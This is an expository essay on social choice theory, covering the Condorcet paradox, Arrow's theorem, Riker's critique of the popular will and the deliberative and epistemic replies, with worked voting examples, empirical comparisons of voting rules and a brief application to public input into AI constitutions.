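# Riker's social choice critique of democracy, the deliberative reply, and what both imply for AI norms drawn from the public

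## Voting, aggregation and the idea of a popular will

Citizens and governments often treat an election or referendum as a way of learning what the people want, and think officials ought to act on the result. This assumes that a group of voters wants something as a whole and that the vote shows what that is. Mathematical work on voting gives reasons to doubt this, and in 1982 the American political scientist William Riker concluded from that work that no election result can stand for the will of the people. Theorists who put discussion at the center of democracy answered that people change their minds by talking, and that a vote after good discussion may mean more than Riker allowed.

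The dispute depends on a few ideas from social choice theory, which studies how a group can turn its members' views into one decision.

### Alternatives, profiles and aggregation rules

In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), the economist Kenneth Arrow took an example from recent bills in the United States Congress on federal aid to schools. Members had three options, usually called alternatives: no aid (x), aid to public schools only (y), or aid to both public and parochial (church-run) schools (z). Suppose the members form three equal blocs. The first distrusts federal spending on schools, so it ranks the alternatives x, y, z. The second mainly wants to help public schools and would accept aid to church schools to get it, so it ranks them y, z, x. The third wants aid for every school but prefers no program to one that excludes church schools, so it ranks them z, x, y.

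| Bloc | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x (no aid) | y (public schools only) | z (both) |
| 2 | y (public schools only) | z (both) | x (no aid) |
| 3 | z (both) | x (no aid) | y (public schools only) |

A list of this kind, with a ranking for every participant, is called a profile. An aggregation rule turns a profile, or some other record of individual opinion, into a collective choice or ranking. Voting rules are the most familiar example. A rule might count only first choices, in which case the three blocs tie. It might compare the alternatives two at a time, or copy one member's ranking and ignore everybody else's. Three people voting on just two alternatives, with a tie as a possible result, could use any of 3^8, or 6,561, different rules, by a formula in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*. Most of these would be absurd,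 so theorists need criteria for an acceptable rule.

### The Condorcet paradox

The obvious way to define what a group wants is as what most of its members want. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French Enlightenment thinker, recommended in 1785 that groups vote on alternatives in pairs, and he showed in the same work how this method can fail. In the schools example, the first and third blocs prefer no aid (x) to aid for public schools only (y), so x beats y by two thirds to one third. The first and second blocs prefer y to z, and the second and third prefer z to x. Majorities therefore prefer x to y, y to z, and z to x, a pattern called a majority cycle.

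This profile has no Condorcet winner, meaning an alternative that beats every other in a head-to-head majority vote. If Congress passes nothing, two thirds of its members would rather have aid for both kinds of school. If it funds both, two thirds would rather fund only public schools, and if it funds only public schools, two thirds would rather have no program. In each case the objectors agree on a specific replacement, which makes their complaint stronger than ordinary disappointment at losing a vote. Every bloc has a consistent ranking, and the inconsistency appears only when majority voting combines them.

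The philosopher Christian List (2017), in *Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice*, compares the popular will to one person's preferences. Somebody who preferred apples to bananas and bananas to coconuts, but coconuts to apples, would count as irrational. A popular will that consists of majority preferences can have the same defect.

Majority voting does not always produce a cycle. If the third bloc had ranked the bills z-y-x, preferring some aid to none, y would have beaten both rivals and been the Condorcet winner. The rankings would then have fitted a single line from less aid to more, a pattern that theorists call single-peaked and that prevents cycles. Arrow claimed only that some patterns of preference produce the paradox, not that it must occur.

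### Arrow's theorem

A natural response to the paradox is to look for a better rule than voting in pairs. Condorcet's contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda and, in the nineteenth century, Charles Dodgson (better known as Lewis Carroll) did this by studying particular rules. Arrow started instead with the conditions an acceptable rule would have to meet, and showed that no rule meets all of them when there are three or more alternatives.

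The theorem in its now standard form has five conditions. Any four of them can be met together, and for each condition the table gives a rule that violates only that one.

| Condition | What it requires | A rule that breaks only this condition | Cost of giving it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | The rule handles every possible profile | Majority voting in pairs, for single-peaked profiles only (with an odd number of voters) | The rule has no answer when people disagree in other ways |
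| Collective rationality | The result is a ranking of all the alternatives, perhaps with ties but without cycles | Majority voting in pairs, for all profiles | The group may have no best alternative |
| Pareto principle | If everyone prefers x to y, the group ranks x above y | A fixed ranking that ignores the ballots | The rule can overrule a unanimous group |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The group's ranking of x against y depends only on how individuals rank x against y | The Borda count, which gives points for each place in a voter's ranking | Opinions about z can decide between x and y, and voters may gain by misreporting their rankings |
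| Non-dictatorship | There is no one person whose strict preferences the group always adopts | Copying one person's ranking | The rule is undemocratic |

The proof uses the Condorcet profile. A set of people is decisive if the group must rank one alternative above another whenever everyone in the set does. By the Pareto principle, the whole group is decisive. If a decisive set is split in two, one half can have the ranking x-y-z and the other z-x-y, while everyone outside the set has y-z-x. Both halves prefer x to y, so the group must rank x above y. To avoid a cycle, it must also rank either x above z, as only the first half does, or z above y, as only the second half does. Independence and the Pareto principle then make that half decisive over every pair. Repeated splitting ends with a decisive set of one person, who is a dictator.

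With only two alternatives the difficulty disappears, and majority rule meets all five conditions. A cycle needs at least three alternatives, and with two there is no third alternative to be irrelevant. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is the only rule for two alternatives that accepts every profile, treats all voters alike, treats both alternatives alike and responds positively when voters change their minds. This is an argument from fairness, and it does not show that the result of a vote is correct. Condorcet's jury theorem supports that further claim for questions that have a correct answer, such as whether a defendant is guilty. If each voter has the same better-than-even chance of being right, independently of the others, then a majority is more likely to be right than any one voter. (Three voters who are each right 60 percent of the time reach the right verdict by majority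 about 65 percent of the time.) Such a vote tends to find a fact about the world, not a fact about what the group wants. List also reports a utilitarian argument that majority rule satisfies as many voters as possible, though this favors majority rule only if all voters have an equal stake in the decision.

Much of the later debate concerns whether a reasonable person must accept all five conditions. Few have disputed non-dictatorship, and most objections to the Pareto principle concern special cases, such as two duelists who both want to fight because each overrates his own chances. Universal domain is a demanding condition and more open to question. Three people ranking three alternatives, with ties allowed, can produce 2,197 profiles, and the rule must produce a result for each. Arrow defended the condition for cases in which nobody knows people's preferences beforehand. He accepted that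 a rule need not cover rankings that cannot arise, as when selfish people divide a pie and none would choose a smaller slice.

Of Arrow's conditions, collective rationality bears most directly on the popular will. The economist James Buchanan objected in 1954 that Arrow had applied a standard for individuals to groups, which have no obvious need for a consistent ranking. Arrow later gave a different reason for the condition, which was that without it the outcome depends on the path the group takes. The schools example supports him. If Congress first votes on x against y and then puts the winner against z, it ends with z. If it starts with y against z and then puts the winner against x, it ends with x, although no member has changed his mind. Buchanan's point still has force for somebody who only needs a decision. It is less useful to somebody who claims that the people want aid for both kinds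 of school, since the same preferences, voted on in another order, would have supported the opposite claim. Weakening the condition so that the group's strict preferences must be consistent but its ties need not be does not help much. Allan Gibbard showed that every rule that meets this weaker condition and Arrow's other requirements gives a veto to each member of some group of oligarchs.

Independence is the most disputed of the five conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives an example of what it forbids. Three voters rank four candidates, and the Borda count gives four points for first place, three for second, two for third and one for last. One voter ranks them A-B-C-D and the other two B-A-C-D, so B wins with 11 points to A's 10. If the first voter now moves B to last place, B falls to 9 points and A wins, although every voter still ranks A and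 B in the same order. This looks like a flaw in the Borda count, particularly if the first voter moved B on purpose. Independence rules it out, but also excludes information that seems relevant. The political scientist Gerry Mackie has argued that Arrow's defenders exploit two meanings of "irrelevant". In the American presidential election of 2000, opinions about Abraham Lincoln had no bearing on whether voters preferred Al Gore to George W. Bush. Independence requires a voting rule to ignore opinions about Ralph Nader too when it ranks Gore and Bush, even though Nader was on the ballot.

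Another way out keeps versions of all five conditions but changes what voters submit. Arrow allowed only rankings, because he thought comparing the strength of different people's preferences was meaningless. Suppose voters instead grade each alternative as good, acceptable or poor, and the rule ranks the alternatives by their median grade. With an odd number of voters, this rule meets all five conditions once they are restated for grades, and Arrow acknowledged late in his life that grading was a possibility his theorem had left out. But this solution depends on voters using the grades in roughly the same way. If one person's "good" may be another's "acceptable", the grades carry no more information than rankings do, and a closely related impossibility theorem applies.

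The theorem therefore rules out only a procedure that takes rankings alone, whatever they are, and always builds from them a consistent collective ranking that meets the other conditions. To conclude that there is no popular will, one must also assume that a popular will would have to be such a ranking and that rankings are the only information available. Arrow's vocabulary does not settle the matter, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* describes "preference" in this field as partly a term of art, which need not imply that groups have desires. Riker drew the negative conclusion, while the economist Amartya Sen took the theorem to show that rankings provide too little information for a satisfactory social choice. List reports that Riker's reading has lost support over the years, but he thinks the lesson that no single rule is best for every purpose is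 hard to contest.

### Aggregation and deliberation

These results do not assume selfish voters, though critics sometimes dismiss them on that ground. The objection confuses social choice theory with rational choice theory, which is the study of how individuals behave when they pursue their aims rationally and of the collective results. Social choice theory is the study of what a rule can do with a given set of rankings, whatever the motives behind them, so altruists with the rankings in the schools example would produce the same cycle. In Arrow's 1950 framework, a person may rank social arrangements by his own relative income or by how equal they make everyone. Arrow called rankings that include such standards of fairness "values", as opposed to "tastes", and thought they were the ones that mattered for judging social welfare.

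A more serious complaint is that the theory takes people's rankings as given. Deliberative democrats hold that a decision gets its legitimacy from reasoned public discussion among people who treat each other as equals, and that voting alone cannot provide it. Some define deliberation as an ideal in which nobody has power over anybody else and all argue for the common good, while others include almost any talk before a vote. List takes a middle course and defines it as a procedure designed to promote discussion that is substantive (about the alternatives and the reasons for them), balanced and civil. If such discussion regularly ended in unanimity, there would be nothing left to aggregate and Arrow's theorem would not matter. It rarely does, though a few organizations, such as the Quakers, decide by consensus. In practice people talk and then vote, so the problem of aggregation remains for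 the rankings they hold after the discussion. Social choice theorists and deliberative democrats worked largely separately until the 1990s, when some writers began to ask whether discussion might change rankings in ways that make cycles less likely.

Some AI developers have since invited members of the public to propose, discuss or vote on principles for an AI constitution, a written list that a developer uses to train an AI system or govern its behavior. A developer who then says that the system follows the public's values is making the kind of claim that Riker attacked. The participants may face many more than three alternatives, and somebody has to choose the rule that combines their answers. The developer could put each principle to a separate yes-or-no vote, where the case for majority rule is strongest, but it would still have to show that the winning principles make sense together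 and that the public would want them as a set.

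## Riker's argument that the popular will is meaningless

In *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), Riker used the results of Arrow and his successors to challenge common beliefs about democracy. Forty years earlier, the economist Joseph Schumpeter had attacked the idea of a popular will, arguing that individuals' political opinions are too indefinite and incoherent to form one. But Riker's argument holds even if every citizen has fully formed and rational opinions, as the political theorist Sean Ingham observes in *Social choice theory, populism, and popular control* (2013).

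Riker used "populism" in the book for two claims: that what the people want, as a body, ought to be policy, and that the people are free when their wishes are law. The word often means hostility to elites now, but he did not use it that way. If voting does not reveal what the people want, Riker wrote, then they "speak in meaningless tongues" and have given no command that anyone could obey. He therefore called populism empty, not immoral. He defended an alternative he named liberalism, which requires only that citizens be able to vote officials out of office.

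### The premises

The argument runs through the whole book and comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. Reasonable voting rules can pick different winners from the same profile, and none of these rules is clearly the fairest.
2. Majority voting in pairs can produce a cycle, so that every alternative loses to some other.
3. People who control the agenda or vote strategically can change the outcome.
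4. Nobody can tell from the result whether any of this has happened.
5. A result therefore cannot stand for what the people want.

In *Can Populism Be Defended* (2006), the political scientist Keith Dowding illustrates most of these premises with an example adapted from Mackie's *Democracy Defended* (2003). Nine people are going to a reception where the caterer will serve only one drink. Five are from a business school and like beer best and coffee second. The other four are teetotal theologians, who put coffee first and beer last. The organizer can compare the drinks in pairs or use the Borda count, here with points starting from zero for last place.

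| Drinks on the list | Ballots | Rule | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six, with beer the only alcohol | Sincere | Majority voting in pairs | Beer, by 5 votes to 4 over coffee |
| The same six | Sincere | Borda count | Coffee, with 40 points to beer's 25 |
| Ten, with wine, gin, whisky and vodka added | Sincere | Borda count | Beer, with 61 points to coffee's 56 |
| The same ten | Theologians reverse their order of the alcoholic drinks | Borda count | Coffee, with 56 points to beer's 45 |

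The two rules produce different winners from the short list, even though the preferences are the same. An organizer who wants alcohol can get it under the Borda count by lengthening the list. The business school ranks the new drinks between beer and coffee, so each of its five ballots gives beer four more points and coffee none. The theologians rank the new drinks below beer and coffee, so each of their four ballots gives both four more points. In total, beer gains 36 points and coffee gains 16. The theologians can respond by pretending to prefer vodka to beer. Theologians who really preferred vodka would submit the same ballots, so nobody could detect the strategy even by reading all nine. This example contains no cycle, because beer beats every other drink head-to-head, but there is one in the school bills.

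Riker supported the premises with invented examples in which several familiar voting rules pick different winners from the same set of voter preferences, theorems about how far a series of majority votes can move policy when the options differ in more than one respect, and episodes from American history.

### Arbitrary and meaningless

Riker called the results of votes both arbitrary and meaningless, two charges that depend on different premises. A result is arbitrary if the voters' preferences do not settle it by themselves, because the procedure helped to produce it. Dowding explains that "arbitrary" does not mean random, or even unpredictable. Riker illustrated the charge of arbitrariness with an omniscient observer named Zeus, who knows every voter's true tastes but cannot predict the outcome until he learns how the group will combine them (quoted in Kurrild-Klitgaard 2014, *Empirical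 social choice*). The first two premises support this charge, together with the part of the third that concerns agendas. The fourth premise does not matter here, since Zeus can detect everything.

The charge of meaninglessness concerns people who know less than Zeus, and it depends on strategic voting and on the fourth premise. In Riker's words, "unmanipulated outcomes are meaningless because they cannot be distinguished from manipulated ones." This would be a problem even if every profile had one correct winner, because the ballots might not record the true profile. (Riker was loose with the word, and also called the popular will meaningless on the ground that Arrow had shown there is no such thing.)

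Riker needed both charges because a populist can retreat from a strong position to a weaker one. The strong populist believes there is one correct way to combine preferences, and Riker took Arrow's theorem to refute this. The weaker populist admits that several rules are defensible but proposes that a society adopt one in advance and treat its winners as the popular will. The disagreement between rules is then no longer much of an objection. Riker replied that every such rule can be manipulated, so the winner may not be the alternative the same rule would have chosen from sincere ballots.

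Riker's second charge, as he stated it, goes further than his evidence. In a summary quoted by Kurrild-Klitgaard, he wrote that the social choice is "sometimes" as much an artifact of imperfect methods as of what people truly want, and that we usually do not know when. Elsewhere he said that all outcomes are meaningless. The economist Bryan Caplan, in Bet On It's *Riker and the Mathematician's Fallacy*, accuses him of treating a hypothetical possibility as a fact. Mackie (2009), in *The Reception of Social Choice Theory by Democratic Theory*, identifies the mistake more exactly. He argues that although any one vote might conceal manipulation, it does not follow that all votes taken together might, just as a bank may know that few of its notes are forged without knowing which ones. Dowding accepts that Riker sometimes reasoned this way but thinks the main argument does not need it.

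### Removing officials

Riker still thought elections were useful. He worried that oppression and inefficiency endangered liberty, and expected officials who could be voted out to be less guilty of either. On this view, officials cannot take policy instructions from an election, which is at best "an intermittent, sometimes random, even perverse, popular veto." The Cato Institute's *Populist Political Choices Are Meaningless* likens this to the view of the economist Friedrich Hayek, who valued democracy as a "sanitary precaution" against the abuse of power.

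Riker distrusted institutions that claimed to do more, such as a proposed national system of grand juries to instruct members of Congress, or push-button voting in place of a legislature. His main safeguard against populism was to keep the constitutional limits on government that the United States inherited from the eighteenth century. He also hoped citizens would learn some social choice theory, but he called this "a task for generations" in a passage that Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2013) reproduces.

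A vote to remove an official also depends on a voting rule, an agenda and possibly strategic voting. If these make a vote on policy meaningless, they would seem to make a vote on a politician meaningless too. Mackie concludes that Riker's liberalism reduces to the random removal of officials, and that Riker could not justify it without appealing to the public good or popular will that he rejected. Random removal would not restrain officials, since they would run the same risk however they behaved.

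Dowding answers that election results can be arbitrary without being random. Riker admitted that voters may throw out a good official and elect a bad one. But the threat of removal works as long as bad officials lose office more often than good ones, and Dowding thinks voters can usually tell them apart well enough for that to happen. Riker's argument is also helped when an incumbent faces a single challenger, because Arrow's difficulty does not arise with only two alternatives. This protection is incomplete, because somebody has to choose the challenger, and a third candidate can save an unpopular incumbent by dividing the opposition.

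Dowding's defense is plausible, but it weakens Riker's case against populism. If bad officials tend to lose, a defeat is some evidence that voters judged the official to be bad. Riker would then be relying on a tendency across many elections, whereas he rejected populism because nobody can be sure of any single result. Dowding denies that the tendency supports populism, which he regards as a different interpretation of the same elections. He may be right that the tendency does not establish a popular will. But if imperfect evidence is good enough for removing officials, Riker cannot dismiss a vote on policy merely because its evidence is imperfect.

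### Votes as evidence of the common good

Another reply is that Riker misdescribed what populists believe. He assumed that for a populist the vote defines the general will, so that without a unique result there is no general will. Jules Coleman and John Ferejohn rejected this assumption in a 1986 article, as did Joshua Cohen in another that year. Cohen added that he could think of no theorist who held such a view. As Mackie recounts their position, a populist can hold that the common good exists independently of any vote and that voting provides imperfect evidence of it. This is usually called the epistemic conception of democracy, because it treats voting as a way of finding something out. Similarly, the verdict in a criminal trial is evidence of whether the defendant is guilty but does not make him guilty.

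Dowding points out that Riker began with a definition of this kind, describing the general will as the "objectively correct common interest" of the citizens, which a vote would discover if everyone considered only that interest. Riker then moved to votes that express preferences and criticized those.

If a vote is only evidence, a disagreement between two voting rules is less damaging. When two medical tests disagree about a patient, that doesn't show he has no illness. A vote may also narrow the possibilities to a few rather than point to one answer. Condorcet's jury theorem gives some reason to expect votes to be good evidence, and List and Robert Goodin extended it in 2001 to choices among several alternatives. They found that even plurality voting, in which the alternative with the most first choices wins, identifies the correct answer fairly well, though not quite as well as the Borda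 count or voting in pairs.

All this depends on the voters' competence and motives. If they are worse than chance on average and judge independently, a larger electorate is more likely to choose the wrong answer. Cohen noted that citizens who know what would serve the public may still be tempted to vote for their own interests, so institutions have to encourage people to vote on their judgment of the common good. Some questions may also have no correct answer, which Coleman and Ferejohn's approach allows for. In such cases the group needs only an accepted way to settle the matter.

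Mackie thinks the reply corrects Riker's picture of the populist but does not defeat his argument. Suppose one policy is best for everyone and most voters recognize it. If whoever controls the agenda can still lead the group to a different policy, the result is poor evidence of what is best. If nobody can tell when this has happened, observers do not know which results to trust. Voting would then be a bad way to find the common good, even though it exists.

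Mackie therefore argues that Riker's critics have to attack his premises. Mackie requires a democratic voting rule to give each person's view equal weight and to choose something as close as practicable to what the most individuals would choose. Riker's premises imply that no rule can do both. Mackie replies that the premises describe rare or trivial events. He reads the evidence as showing that cycles hardly occur among the preferences of large electorates, that the common voting rules tend to agree when applied to real preferences, and that agenda control has limited importance.

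### Dowding's partial defense of Riker

Dowding admires the historical part of *Democracy Defended*, in which Mackie re-examined the alleged cases of agenda manipulation and found the evidence for them weak or absent. Dowding agrees that such manipulation is not everywhere, but he still thinks Riker was right on the more basic point that no method of counting rankings is the correct way to represent what a group wants.

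In the reception example, many people would side with the theologians, who will have nothing to drink if the caterer serves beer. The Borda count supports them when the list has six drinks but chooses beer when it has ten, although they object to beer just as strongly in both cases. Its support for them in the first case is therefore not a good reason to prefer it. The points reflect how many alternatives lie between beer and coffee on a ballot, which is a poor measure of how much anyone cares. Dowding concludes that our sympathy for the theologians has nothing to do with a general will. We think their objection to alcohol deserves more weight than any equal vote would give it, and the liberal solution is to protect them with a right that the majority cannot override.

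Dowding's other argument for Riker is less convincing. He says that nearly all of us vote tactically, because the person we would most like to see in office is almost never on the ballot. A short ballot makes cycles less likely, but only by leaving out most of what people might want. He concludes that Riker was right that votes do not reveal our true preferences over all the possibilities. But he suspects that this conclusion achieves little if people use it to praise markets over democracy. Someone who buys a pint of beer instead of a bottle of champagne shows what he prefers at those prices and on his income, not that he likes beer better. A vote likewise shows what people prefer among the options on offer, which is useful information, though less than Riker's populist wanted.

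### Control without a popular will

Ingham accepts much of what Riker says about cycles but thinks Riker drew the wrong political lesson. Riker's liberalism requires only that voters be able to remove officials. Ingham imagines an election in which the incumbent stays in office unless a challenger wins a majority and a hundred dice all come up six. This election meets Riker's requirement because removal is possible, but the dice have only a 1 in 6^100 chance of all coming up six, so no official would worry about being removed.

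Requiring that any majority be able to remove an incumbent with certainty does not solve the problem. In Ingham's second example, everybody is free to run for office, but only members of a privileged class do. These candidates all hold the same policy views, which most citizens reject, and they do not care about office for its own sake, so voters can replace one with another as often as they like without affecting policy. The objection to this system has to be that the government ignores what citizens want, and Riker had ruled out such claims. Dowding's version of liberalism handles the dice example better, since it requires that bad conduct raise the risk of removal, but it too assumes that voters have better candidates to turn to.

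Ingham compares citizens who elect representatives to a passenger in a taxi. The passenger controls where the taxi goes if the driver would take him wherever he wanted. If he has no consistent wishes about the destination, it is unclear what his control would consist of. A man who drives himself is in control even if he changes his mind and goes in circles. Citizens who vote directly on laws are like the man driving himself, because any majority of them can pass or block a law whether or not majority preferences form a cycle. Cycles are therefore a bigger problem for representative government, which Riker favored, than for direct democracy, which he distrusted. The argument does not show that direct democracy governs well, and Ingham does not claim that it does.

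In a later work, *Social Choice and Popular Control*, Ingham (2016) defines a kind of control over policy that does not depend on a popular will. He argues that majorities in a representative democracy can have this control even when every policy would lose to some other policy. He tests the idea on a hard case, in which the government only redistributes resources among citizens. If three people divide a sum of money by majority vote, two of them can always do better by taking more from the third, so every division can be defeated. Ingham uses a game-theoretic model to show that majorities can still have control in his sense.

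His book *Rule by Multiple Majorities* (2018) develops this into a general theory, in which several overlapping majorities can have control at the same time. In the schools example, any two of the three blocs form a majority. These three majorities want different things, so no bill could satisfy them all, but an official might have reason to fear each one. On this account, popular control means that majorities have power over those who govern, which doesn't require identifying a single policy that the people want. This is a substantial reply to Riker's claim that only a veto remains, but it doesn't support an official who says that a particular law is the people's will.

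### From no unique answer to no meaning

Riker's inference holds against that official whenever majorities cycle or reasonable rules disagree about the winner. More information would not help the official, since even Zeus would need someone to tell him which rule to use. At the reception, the organizer can truthfully say that beer won under the rule he chose, but not that the group as a whole wants beer.

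The ballots still provide some information about the group's preferences. All nine guests prefer coffee to water, tea, milk and pop, so any rule that respects unanimous preferences will reject those four. With the longer list, all nine also prefer beer to the other alcoholic drinks. Only the choice between beer and coffee depends on the method. Mackie makes a similar point about an election with two leading candidates and two fringe ones. It would be disappointing if a counting error elected the wrong leading candidate, but outrageous if a rule elected a fringe one. The schools example is less favorable to him, because unanimity excludes none of its three alternatives.

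How much manipulation weakens voting results as evidence depends on how common it is. Suppose a group decides many questions with two alternatives each, and manipulators secretly reverse one result in five. Someone who took every result at face value would still be right about the honest outcome four times in five, without knowing which results were false. The results would become worthless as evidence only if manipulators reversed about half of them. Riker's conclusion that all outcomes are meaningless therefore needs a claim about how often manipulation succeeds, because showing that it is possible and hard to detect is not enough.

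## Why different voting rules pick different winners

Riker's first premise was that reasonable voting rules can choose different winners from the same profile. At the reception, two rules picked different drinks. With more voters and alternatives, five familiar rules can produce five different winners. Suppose 55 people rank five alternatives as follows.

| Voters | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
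|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | a | d | e | c | b |
| 12 | b | e | d | c | a |
| 10 | c | b | e | d | a |
| 9 | d | c | e | b | a |
| 4 | e | b | d | c | a |
| 2 | e | c | d | b | a |

### Five rules, five winners

Plurality voting counts only first choices, so a wins with 18 votes, although the other 37 voters all put a last.

A two-candidate runoff holds a second vote between the two alternatives with the most first choices. Here those are a and b, and b wins by 37 votes to 18.

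Instant runoff eliminates the alternative with the fewest votes in each round, then transfers each of its ballots to the remaining alternative ranked highest on that ballot.

| Count | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choices | 18 | 12 | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| After e drops out | 18 | 16 | 12 | 9 | – |
| After d drops out | 18 | 16 | 21 | – | – |
| After b drops out | 18 | – | 37 | – | – |

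The winner is c, which was third on first choices and gained from every elimination.

The Borda count, which gives four points for a first place, three for a second and so on down to none for last, elects d. Candidate d gets 136 points from nine first places, 18 second places, 18 third places and 10 fourth places. The other totals are 134 for e, 107 for c, 101 for b and 72 for a.

Majority voting in pairs elects e, which beats a by 37 to 18, b by 33 to 22, c by 36 to 19 and d by 28 to 27. This profile contains no cycle. The majority ranking is e, d, c, b, a, the reverse of the order by first choices.

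### What each rule counts as support

Plurality treats a voter's second choice and last choice alike, so it can elect an alternative, such as alternative a, that would lose to every other head-to-head. In simulated elections, *Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?* (2026) found that plurality did this much more often than any commonly studied ranked rule. In the same simulations, the Condorcet winner often had the fewest first choices, as e does. Instant runoff can never elect such a candidate, because it eliminates the candidate with the fewest first choices at the first count.

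Instant runoff uses more of the ballot than plurality does, but unevenly. *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data* (Fox and Bruyns, 2025) quotes the philosopher Michael Dummett, who called the multi-winner version of the rule "quasi-chaotic" because it counts the lower choices of some voters and only the first choices of others. In the example, the 18 people who rank a first all rank d second, but the count never reaches their second choices. The rule also eliminates e in the first round, although every voter ranks e in the top three. People who think a winner needs a core of committed supporters may see e's early elimination as a merit.

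The Borda count and pairwise majority both use the whole of every ballot. The mathematician Donald Saari (2022) points out in *Selecting a voting method* that an alternative's Borda score is the total number of votes it would collect in all its pairwise contests. This total is 134 for e (37 + 33 + 36 + 28) and 136 for d (37 + 29 + 43 + 27). Under pairwise majority, only the winner of each contest matters, so e's one-vote victory over d is enough to rank e above d. The Borda count adds up the votes, so d's larger win over c more than makes up for its loss to e.

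Nitzan and Nitzan, in *Balancing Democracy*, treat the choice between these two rules as a conflict between respecting majorities and respecting strength of preference. They measure how much of one principle each rule sacrifices and conclude that majority rule does better than the Borda count, and plurality better than both. Their comparison assumes that Borda points indicate something about strength of preference, which Dowding denied in the case of the theologians.

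### The dispute over independence

The Borda count violates Arrow's independence condition, which pairwise majority satisfies. If three of the 12 voters who rank b first moved c above d, d would fall to 133 points and e would win, even though no voter had changed the order in which they rank d and e. If c withdrew, e would also win, by 98 points to 93.

Arrow's condition covers the first of these two cases, in which the alternatives stay the same and opinions about a third one change. Another condition, contraction consistency, covers the second. It requires that removing a losing alternative not change the winner. Mackie argues that writers who defended Arrow's condition as obvious were often defending contraction consistency by mistake. He doubts that even contraction consistency always holds for a reasonable person. Someone might rank cold war first, hot war second and disarmament last,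 because disarming would mean surrender. If hot war became impossible, she could sensibly prefer disarmament to cold war.

Dowding replies that disarmament means something different once there is no threat of war, so her preferences were consistent. He argues that we understand people's choices by assuming they are consistent and, when they seem not to be, looking for what changed. This is a good answer for individuals but is weaker for a voting rule, because a group has no private reasons to discover. Dowding himself says that rational choice theory predicts inconsistent groups.

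Mackie argues against Arrow's independence condition using an earlier stage of the reception story. At first, the business school shared the reception with four lawyers, who ranked coffee first and beer second. Beer won under the Borda count by 41 points to 40. Then four theologians replaced the lawyers. They also preferred coffee to beer, so the guests still split five to four between the two drinks, and independence required the same result. But the theologians ranked beer last, and coffee won under the Borda count. Mackie thinks a voting rule should be allowed to respond to such a change.

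Dowding's answer, the example of the longer drinks list, is a strong objection to treating Borda points as a measure of how strongly voters feel. It does not show that opinions about other alternatives are irrelevant. Because the example changes which options are available, it bears more directly on contraction consistency than on Arrow's independence condition. Mackie also cites experiments by Davies and colleagues in which almost all participants rejected independence. This result makes it hard to call the condition self-evident, though a popular intuition can be wrong.

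Saari objects that a rule satisfying independence has to treat each pair of candidates separately and ignore information from the other pairs. He imagines 30 voters and six candidates. Ten voters rank them Ann, Barb, Connie, Deanna, Elaine, Fred. Another ten use the same order but put Ann last, and the final ten move both Ann and Barb to the end, with Barb last. Everybody prefers Connie to Fred. Yet Barb beats Connie, Ann beats Barb and Fred beats Ann, each by 20 votes to 10, so Fred can win a series of pairwise votes. Adding up each candidate's votes across all the pairs gives Connie 120 and Fred 30.

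Saari's example contains a majority cycle, the situation in which pairwise voting is weakest. When there is a Condorcet winner, combining the pairs can overrule a majority, as it does when the Borda count ranks d above e or, at the reception, coffee above beer. People can reasonably accept independence because they want the choice between two alternatives to depend on those two alone, or reject it because they think the rest of the ballot is evidence. Dropping the condition therefore allows the Borda count but does not show that it is the correct rule.

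Breaking independence in principle also differs from breaking it often. *Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms* (2025) scored five rules on ballots from Scottish local elections, partly by how stable their rankings were when candidates were removed. The Borda count most often had the best score, ahead of plurality and the multi-winner version of instant runoff. (Pairwise majority was not among the five.)

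### How often the rules disagree on real ballots

Mackie claims that the common voting rules give different results in contrived examples but not on real preferences. This claim rests partly on research by the psychologist Michel Regenwetter and colleagues. *The Unexpected Empirical Consensus Among Consensus Methods* (2007) analyzed four American Psychological Association elections in which voters ranked five candidates, probably sincerely in the researchers' view. The researchers used several statistical models of the ballots to work out the results under plurality, the Borda count and pairwise majority, and found strong support for agreement among the three. Four elections in one professional body are a narrow basis for a general claim, but larger collections of ballots have since become available.

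*Comparative Analysis of Counting Methods Using Documented Ranked Preference Elections* (Calia, Conigliari and colleagues, 2023) recounts 521 single-winner elections, mostly political, the rest from trade unions and similar bodies. It compares plurality, instant runoff, the Borda count, pairwise majority and Baldwin's method, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest Borda points. All five chose the same winner in 85.4 percent of the elections. The table gives the rate of agreement for each pair of rules discussed here. Figures for pairwise majority leave out the 1 percent of elections without a Condorcet winner.

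| | Borda count | Pairwise majority | Instant runoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 89.4% | 91.3% | 91.4% |
| Borda count | – | 94.8% | 93.7% |
| Pairwise majority | – | – | 98.4% |

These rates are high, but in about one election in seven at least one rule would have produced a different winner. Most often that rule was plurality, which most Americans vote under.

The figures may also overstate how often the rules would agree if every voter ranked all the candidates. In 430 of the elections for which Calia and colleagues examined voters' habits, 41.8 percent of voters ranked only one candidate. If everyone did that, all the rules would agree, whatever the voters thought of the other candidates. Some contests were hardly competitive, such as Hawaii's 2020 Democratic presidential primary, which Joe Biden won after his last rival had withdrawn. Plurality and the Borda count agreed in only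 76.8 percent of the 69 elections in unions and similar bodies. Fox and Bruyns report a similar low point from McCune and McCune, another study of American ballots, in which plurality and one version of the Borda count agreed about 76 percent of the time.

The Borda count has several versions because incomplete ballots can be scored in different ways. If a voter ranks only three of five candidates, one version gives those three 5, 4 and 3 points and the others nothing. Another gives the three only 3, 2 and 1, so that a short ballot carries less weight. A third gives them 5, 4 and 3 and divides the remaining 3 points equally between the two unranked candidates. The organizer's choice of version can affect who wins.

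Larger, more recent studies mostly support Mackie, at least for political elections. *Empirical Analysis of Ranked Choice Voting Methods*, released by the Institute for Mathematics and Democracy in 2025, covers about 4,000 real elections, roughly half of them political contests in the United States, Australia and Scotland. The paper finds that instant runoff and pairwise majority almost always pick the same winner, and it judges them the best-performing methods. Saari instead recommends the Borda count, so experts still disagree about which rule is best, even though the leading rules usually elect the same person.

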